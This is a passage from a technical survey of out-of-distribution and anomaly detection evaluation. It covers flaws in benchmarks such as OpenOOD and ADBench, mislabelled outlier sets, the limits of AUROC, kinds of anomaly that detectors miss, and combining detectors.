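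The table gives average AUROCs. The first detector combines two measurements of an image's Mahalanobis distances to the classes and has nothing to tune. The second has one adjustable constant, which the researchers chose using the outliers that OpenOOD sets aside for tuning.

| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new outlier dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new outlier dataset |
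|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers used | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant tuned | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Linear, 13 measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, fitting a detector to all the features seemed to improve the AUROC by almost 0.1, but only about a quarter of the gain carried over to a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on new datasets than the one that used no outliers. Tuning a single constant using outliers did no harm, so researchers need not avoid them entirely.

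For a linear detector, the loss has a simple formula. Let Δ be the displacement from the average features of normal images to those of the test outliers, measured relative to the usual spread of the features. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. A detector fitted to the test dataset separates it from normal data by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. One fitted to the other datasets points in a different direction and achieves only ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the difference is

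‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

If ‖Δ‖ is 2 and the angle is 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1 and the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.760. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

The angle depends on the detector's inputs. Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. Only the first could learn that a certain outlier dataset lies near certain classes. With 13 parameters in each detector, the AUROC on ImageNet fell by 0.115 on a new dataset for the first and by 0.023 for the second. The number of parameters mattered much less. Raising it from 13 to about 540,000, with the same inputs, increased the drop in AUROC by only 0.016.

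Training on more outlier datasets reduced the loss, which was still falling when the researchers ran out of datasets. This agrees with the earlier evidence that varied examples help.

Tuning without any real outliers would avoid the problem but is difficult. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that people who use noisy or altered images as substitutes must still decide how much to alter them. Their method treats some of the normal classes as outliers and retrains the classifier on the rest. When Lee and Kang tried it on CIFAR-100, it did worse than the detector with nothing to tune, and the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes were treated as outliers.

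### Outliers that are not outliers

Wrong labels also make a test inaccurate. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. The table shows how many contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, excluding unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Share with a normal object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
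| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors involve whole classes. The "hayfield" pictures in Places, for example, show hay, which is an ImageNet class. Other errors are incidental, such as the zebras among the "striped" pictures in Textures.

These errors limit how well a detector can score. Suppose a perfect detector gives images with normal objects the same scores as other normal images. On a set like Species, where 57% of the outlier images are mislabelled, it accepts 95% of those mislabelled images, so its FPR@95 is 54% instead of zero. Its AUROC is 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.72.

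Mislabelled test images lower the scores of strong detectors most. One picture of a flying fox, used as an outlier, has oranges in the background, and oranges are a normal class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which counted as an error. An older network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the image counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species, the share of outliers accepted as normal fell by 33 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 26 for the classifier's confidence.

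Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked each image individually. They chose varied and difficult classes rather than a representative sample because nobody can sample randomly from everything a detector might encounter.

The normal data can also contain outliers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 images in ImageNet's validation set that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators found that 962 did show one of these classes and 655 clearly showed something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. They could not settle the rest. A detector that flags all 655 is correct, but the usual test counts them as false alarms. These images would make up about a quarter of the 2,500 false alarms that a 5% rate allows on the set's 50,000 images.

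The 655 images are very hard to detect as outliers. Every combination of network and detector that the team tried accepted at least 51% of them. By the team's figures, 51% is 3.8 times the rate on NINCO, which implies that the best combination accepted about 13% of NINCO. The people who built ImageNet had already misjudged these images, so the results show how detectors do on lookalikes, not on outliers in general.

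### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

OpenOOD version 1.5 tests about 40 methods on four normal datasets and uses separate outliers for training, tuning and testing. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far outliers are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by content on ImageNet because it is so varied. They instead classed the sets that existing detectors did worst on as near, so near outliers are harder on ImageNet by definition.

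The tuning outliers and test outliers belong to different classes but sometimes come from the same source. For ImageNet, the tuning outliers are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which is also a test set. Lee and Kang's results show that sharing a source matters little for methods with one or two settings, but it could inflate the scores of a more flexible method.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods. ASH sets most of the activations in one of the network's later layers to zero before computing its score.

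| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Distance to nearest normal features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

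No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so anyone who tested it on only one would have misjudged its performance on the other.

Averages within a group also hide large differences between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance averages 0.743 on ImageNet's far outliers, but *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 0.898 on Textures and 0.637 on iNaturalist.

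SSB-hard makes detectors look worse at finding near outliers on ImageNet than they are. If 42% of its images show normal objects, a perfect detector of the kind described above would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on SSB-hard, and about 0.90 on average over SSB-hard and NINCO. On NINCO alone, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a detector that uses a vision-language model. The same method reached 0.918 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers.

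OpenOOD also has a harder version in which altered, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's classes count as normal. Most methods' AUROCs on near outliers were more than 0.1 lower than in the standard version. The AUROC for the method that uses the classifier's highest probability as its score fell from 0.760 to 0.608. For a user who wants to catch only new content, these figures are more relevant than the standard ones.

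Zhang and colleagues left density models of whole images out of the OpenOOD benchmark because nobody had made them work well on ImageNet and they were generally less competitive than classifier-based methods. OpenOOD therefore tests density scores computed from a classifier's features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, but not those computed from pixels.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are. This makes results comparable between test sets, but AUROC doesn't measure what share of a detector's alarms will be correct. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier, and a detector catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 outliers and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

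This detector is excellent by the usual standard, with an AUROC of 0.99 if its scores for normal inputs and outliers follow Gaussians of equal spread. The user can raise the threshold until half of the alarms are correct, but the detector then catches only half of the outliers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending 50 extra castings for a second look is much less disruptive than stopping a production line 50 times.

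Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make a different complaint, that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every outlier scores higher than every normal input, the AUROC is 1 whether the gap between the groups is wide or tiny. They propose the *area under the threshold curve* (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate and the share of missed outliers, each plotted against the threshold. A lower AUTC is better. Two of their made-up detectors have a perfect AUROC, but their AUTCs are 0.05 and 0.43.

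A wide gap makes it easier to choose a threshold that will keep working. But rescaling the scores, for example by squaring them, changes the measure even though the detector can still make exactly the same decisions, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Their simpler advice seems more useful. They recommend choosing one threshold without using the test outliers and reporting both kinds of error at that threshold on every outlier set.

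### Grading detection and classification together

A classifier's answer can be wrong because the input is an outlier or because the classifier has confused two familiar classes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose judging both kinds of error together. Their system gives each input one score for outliers and another for the classifier's confidence, and it accepts the input only if both scores pass their thresholds.

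Suppose a test has 100 normal inputs and 20 outliers. The system accepts 80 of the normal inputs, classifying 72 of them correctly, and also accepts 8 outliers. Its *precision*, the share of accepted inputs with a correct answer, is 72/88. Its *recall*, the share of normal inputs that it accepts and classifies correctly, is 72/100. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77.

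The proposed measure, DS-F1 (for "double scoring"), is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. A second measure, DS-AURC, averages the error rate among accepted inputs as the system goes from accepting few normal inputs to accepting all of them.

On OpenOOD, adding an outlier score to the classifier's highest probability helped mostly with far outliers. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, the best combination raised F1 from 0.570 to 0.592 on far outliers, but only from 0.674 to 0.677 on near ones. Improved training helped more, with the team's own training method reaching 0.614 on far outliers and 0.707 on near ones using the classifier's confidence alone.

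Li and colleagues prove that DS-F1 is never lower than the F1 of a single score. This holds because the thresholds are chosen on the test data, where the second threshold can always be set so low that it rejects nothing. A real system needs its thresholds chosen beforehand, which can lower F1. In the same paper, the team chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers and then tested on MNIST digits, where F1 was 0.260 with two scores and 0.249 with the better single score. Choosing the two thresholds on the digits would have raised the two-score F1 to 0.319, so the choice of thresholds mattered far more than the second score. F1 also depends on the proportion of outliers in the test, so it describes a real system only if that proportion is realistic.

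Paplhám and colleagues doubt that one ranking of methods can serve every purpose. They compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate how ambiguous each image was. A picture that people label "cat" as often as "dog" will cause errors whatever the classifier does. Other errors are avoidable, meaning the best possible classifier would not make them. Some methods that ranked near the top at detecting outliers or choosing which images to label next ranked near the bottom at finding avoidable errors, and vice versa.

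The disagreement remains even for perfect scores. The best score for limiting total and avoidable errors together is a weighted sum of the two kinds of expected error for an input. The best score for detecting outliers is the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the classifier's task. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision a score is meant to support.

### What a sound test contains

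A sound test starts from the decision that follows an alarm, because that decision determines what should count as an outlier. If a familiar object in fog should not raise an alarm, the normal test data need to include pictures taken in fog. People should inspect samples of both the normal data and the outliers, and prepare both sets in the same way, since a difference in resizing can be enough for a detector to tell them apart.

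The outliers should come from several sources, and some of those sources should be reserved entirely for the final test. Researchers should choose the method, its settings and its threshold before they look at results on the reserved sources. They should also test a simple score with nothing to tune, as a baseline that a fitted detector has to beat on outliers from a new source.

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of outlier, at a single threshold, along with the share of alarms that would be correct at a realistic proportion of outliers. Estimating that share takes a lot of normal data when outliers are rare. In the example above, the detector needed a false alarm rate of 0.05%, or five in 10,000 normal images, for half its alarms to be correct. A test on 10,000 normal images could easily produce two or nine false alarms by chance instead of five, which would change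 the estimated share.

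## Which kinds of outlier go undetected

A detector can perform well on average across several outlier sets yet almost always miss one kind of outlier. Whether it misses an outlier depends largely on how that outlier differs from the normal data, for example in its position among other points, its colour or the object it shows.

### Local, global, dependency and clustered anomalies

Suppose a pump spends half its time idling and half at full load, and a sensor records its speed and temperature. At idle, the speed averages 500 rpm with a standard deviation of 5 rpm, and the temperature averages 40 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. At full load, the speed averages 3,000 rpm with a standard deviation of 50 rpm, and the temperature averages 80 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. Within each state, the two measurements are independent and Gaussian.

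Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) distinguish four types of anomaly in *ADBench*, the benchmark that supplied the 47 tables discussed earlier. To study each type separately, they removed the original anomalies from real datasets and fitted a model to the normal rows. They then generated new normal rows and anomalies of a single type, and compared 14 detectors that use no labels.

| Type | Example for the pump | How the team generated it | Best detector without labels |
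|---|---|---|---|
| Local: unusual compared with its neighbours | 500 rpm and 43 °C | Multiply the covariances of a Gaussian mixture by 5 | Local outlier factor |
| Global: far from normal data in general | 4,500 rpm and 150 °C | Draw each column uniformly from slightly more than its normal range | Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour |
| Dependency: ordinary values in an unusual combination | 500 rpm and 80 °C | Keep each column's distribution but make the columns independent | Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour |
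| Clustered: anomalies that resemble one another | A faulty sensor that keeps reporting about 2,500 rpm and 200 °C | Multiply the means of the mixture by 5 | One-class support vector machine |

No detector did well on all four types. Local outlier factor, for instance, came second on dependency anomalies but did poorly on clustered ones.

A density score can miss a local anomaly, such as a pump reading of 500 rpm and 43 °C at idle. Only about 1.1% of idle readings are that far from the idle centre. But idle readings are so tightly packed that the density at this point is still about 1.1 times the highest density at full load. A density threshold that flags this reading would also flag every full-load reading. Local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing the density around each point with the density around its neighbours.

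The result for global anomalies matches the theory. Density is the best score when outliers are uniformly distributed, and the distance to the k-th neighbour is a simple estimate of density.

Dependency anomalies, which keep each column's distribution but make the columns independent, are hard to detect unless the columns in normal data depend strongly on one another. For two Gaussian columns with a correlation of 0.5, scoring points by the exact density of the normal data gives an AUROC of only 0.55. The AUROC rises to 0.76 at a correlation of 0.9 and to 0.92 at 0.99.

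Clustered anomalies were hard to detect partly because Han and colleagues left anomalies in the training data, where a tight group of them can look like another normal state. In a separate test, duplicating the anomalies up to six times lowered the median AUROC of the unsupervised detectors by 16%. A density model fitted to clean normal data should detect a distant cluster much more easily.

Clustered anomalies come closest to forming a class, and they were the only type for which labelled examples generally helped more than choosing the right unsupervised detector. On local anomalies, 15 of the 16 methods that used labels never beat local outlier factor, and the other beat it only when more than half of the anomalies were labelled.

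Real data usually mix the types. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) put all four types into every dataset. CBLOF, a clustering method that had the best average in ADBench among detectors that use no labels, scored an AUROC of 0.585, while the paper's own detector scored 0.906. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) notes that an auditor can review only a fixed number of entries, and that benchmarks do not measure which types of anomaly would be among them.

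The type of outlier also affects how hard it is to detect in features of images and text. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that local anomalies, which looked like plausible members of a normal class, were much harder for all the methods it tested to detect than global or dependency anomalies.

### Marks in the wrong colour

Photographs of skin lesions sometimes contain pen marks or colour charts. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that most detectors were better at detecting a mark when it matched the lesion, although one might expect a matching mark to be harder to detect. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

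The team trained classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on photographs without such marks, then tested 40 detectors on photographs with them. They annotated 11,355 images from three public datasets by the colour of the mark. Images with differently coloured marks might also differ in other ways, so they made recoloured copies of the charts that kept their texture. The table gives AUROCs for two detectors that use the classifier's features.

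| Outliers | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| Green, purple or black ink | 0.636 | 0.701 |
| Red, orange or yellow charts | 0.967 | 0.913 |
| The same charts, recoloured black | 0.938 | 0.859 |
| Green, blue, black or grey charts | 0.954 | 0.906 |
| The same charts, in the average lesion colour | 0.961 | 0.890 |

In the paper, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, but only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black. The charts provide firmer evidence, and the gaps between colours are much smaller there. Recolouring the reddish charts black made them harder to detect, as expected, but giving the other charts the lesion colour helped only one of these two detectors.

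Anthony and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each group of marks, which biases all the scores upward. With one choice of network layer, the advantage for red ink disappeared. A test on metal nuts adds little evidence, because it compared only eight images with blue ink and eight with black, and the two inks were almost equally far from the colour of the nuts.

A better test of the cause used chest X-rays. The team trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares at random positions as outliers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell by an average of 6.3% when the squares went from very bright to very dark. The team then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. The effect reversed, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% when the squares went from dark to bright. The squares were the same in both tests, so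 the difference came from the features the classifiers had learned.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the misses to directions in which normal features vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, and changes in a mark's colour tend to fall along them. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap, but identifying them required example outliers in both similar and dissimilar colours. Randomly varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects.

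On the skin photographs with their original marks, the average drop for dissimilar colours was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based scores and 1.5 for scores based on the classifier's confidence. The confidence-based scores had less room to fall because none of the 13 exceeded 0.77 on the original charts. Missing these images matters in practice because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

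### New objects and familiar objects in a new style

A detector can also respond to the wrong kind of change. To test for this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, assembled 31,807 pictures of 637 classes that are not in ImageNet-1k, the normal data. The pictures come from the larger ImageNet collection, so they were gathered in the same way as the normal ones. They removed classes that overlap with normal ones, such as frozen dessert, which includes ice cream, and classes that people cannot easily tell apart, such as viola and violin.

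The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. In the last column, the normal images are sketches of ImageNet-1k classes, so a detector of new content should accept them. ViM combines a classifier's features with its outputs.

| Score | OpenImage-O against normal photographs | ImageNet-OOD against normal photographs | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
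| Classifier's largest raw output | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

All the values in the last column are below 0.5, so these scores usually rank a sketch of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. A threshold low enough to catch most unfamiliar objects would also flag most of the sketches.

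ASH improves on the highest probability by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source than the normal data. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH does slightly worse than the highest probability, and no detector in the study improves on it by as much as one point. The gain from using the largest raw output comes from ranking misclassified normal photographs as more normal, which makes that score worse at detecting mistakes. It ranks the outliers almost identically to the highest probability.

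Sketches may be easier to detect than new objects because they are less like the normal photographs. To test this, Yang and colleagues used a network trained on other images to measure each picture's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k photograph, then compared groups of pictures at similar distances. Three newer detectors still caught paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects more readily than photographs of new objects. This result depends on how the network measures distance, but a smaller example also supports it. When a photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence. ViM had ranked the original photograph as more normal than at least 99% of the outliers, but it ranked the zoomed version as more normal than only 62% of them.

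Some of this sensitivity does not depend on training. In untrained networks with random weights, detectors flagged blurred photographs as outliers and rated noisy ones as especially normal. They performed close to chance on ImageNet-OOD.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar images

Scores based on a classifier's outputs work only if outliers get uncertain predictions, but the classifier's probabilities describe only how the known classes compare with one another. Suppose a classifier of cars and trucks gives an image of a truck raw outputs of 7 for "car" and 12 for "truck", and gives an image of a dog −2 and 3. The difference is 5 both times, so the classifier gives both images a 0.993 probability of being a truck.

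Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and found that it was as confident about dogs as about trucks. They found a similar problem in large networks trained on ImageNet. The networks' confidence on pictures labelled "striped" in the Textures dataset covered about the same range as on normal photographs, and scores based on the classifier's outputs separated the two no better than guessing. A few of the striped pictures show zebras, which are a normal class, but the problem was consistent across scores and networks.

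A classifier can also be uncertain about normal images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier may reasonably divide its probability among those classes. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as normal data and ImageNet-OOD as outliers, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Lowering the threshold to accept these photographs would mean accepting more outliers too.

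These errors produce a high overall miss rate. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers. The average miss rates for three other scores computed from the networks' outputs were also above 60%. Even ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network, accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD using the highest class probability.

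The team found high miss rates in text too. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, as outliers. This result is weaker evidence of a fault, because SNLI poses the same task and the model's confident answers may well be correct. The same model missed 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which was adapted from a question-answering dataset.

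Adding more normal data does not always improve detection. Some methods measure the uncertainty about a classifier's weights, on the theory that it will be greatest for inputs far from the training data. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that this uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, and detection got worse. The extra data had reduced uncertainty about how to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which is a different question from whether an image shows any of them.

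### Outliers chosen by an adversary

A detector's average miss rate on a benchmark assumes that outliers occur in the benchmark's proportions. Suppose a detector misses 2% of outliers of 19 kinds and every outlier of a twentieth. If all the kinds are equally common, it misses 6.9% on average, but an adversary may send only the twentieth kind. The worst result on a benchmark gives no upper limit either, because the adversary can look for a kind that nobody has tested. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, conclude that experiments cannot establish security because they measure what happens on average rather than what could happen. They argue for proving limits on specific attacks against specific detectors, which requires stating what the attacker can do.

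### How far combining detectors helps

In all these cases, the outlier differs from the normal data, but the score gives that difference too little weight or the features do not capture it. The same is true of smooth images that a flow predicts too easily, outliers that stand out only in features chosen for them, and kinds of outlier that a detector misses after training on other kinds.

At a fixed false alarm rate, combining detectors with different weaknesses catches more kinds of outlier, but fewer of the kind each detector is best at finding. Suppose each of four detectors finds one kind of outlier with an AUROC of 0.921, as in the Gaussian example, and does no better than chance on the other three. At a 5% false alarm rate, a single detector catches 64% of its own kind and 5% of the others, or about 20% on average. Now suppose an alarm from any of the four flags the input, and their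 false alarms are independent. Each detector's false alarm rate must then be about 1.3% to keep the total at 5%, and together they catch about 43% of every kind. The combination is much better for a team that doesn't know which kind to expect, but a team that knows it will face only one kind would catch more with the detector for that kind.

Combining real detectors does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to a score based on the highest class probability, after putting both on the same scale. The sum outperformed either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM's results were no more consistent. Han and colleagues suggest choosing the combination according to the mix of anomaly types, but a team has to know or guess that mix.

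Combining scores from one network also cannot recover a difference that its features omit, such as the difference between dogs and cats in the earlier test. A second network might separate dogs from cats if it were trained on a different task that required features distinguishing them.
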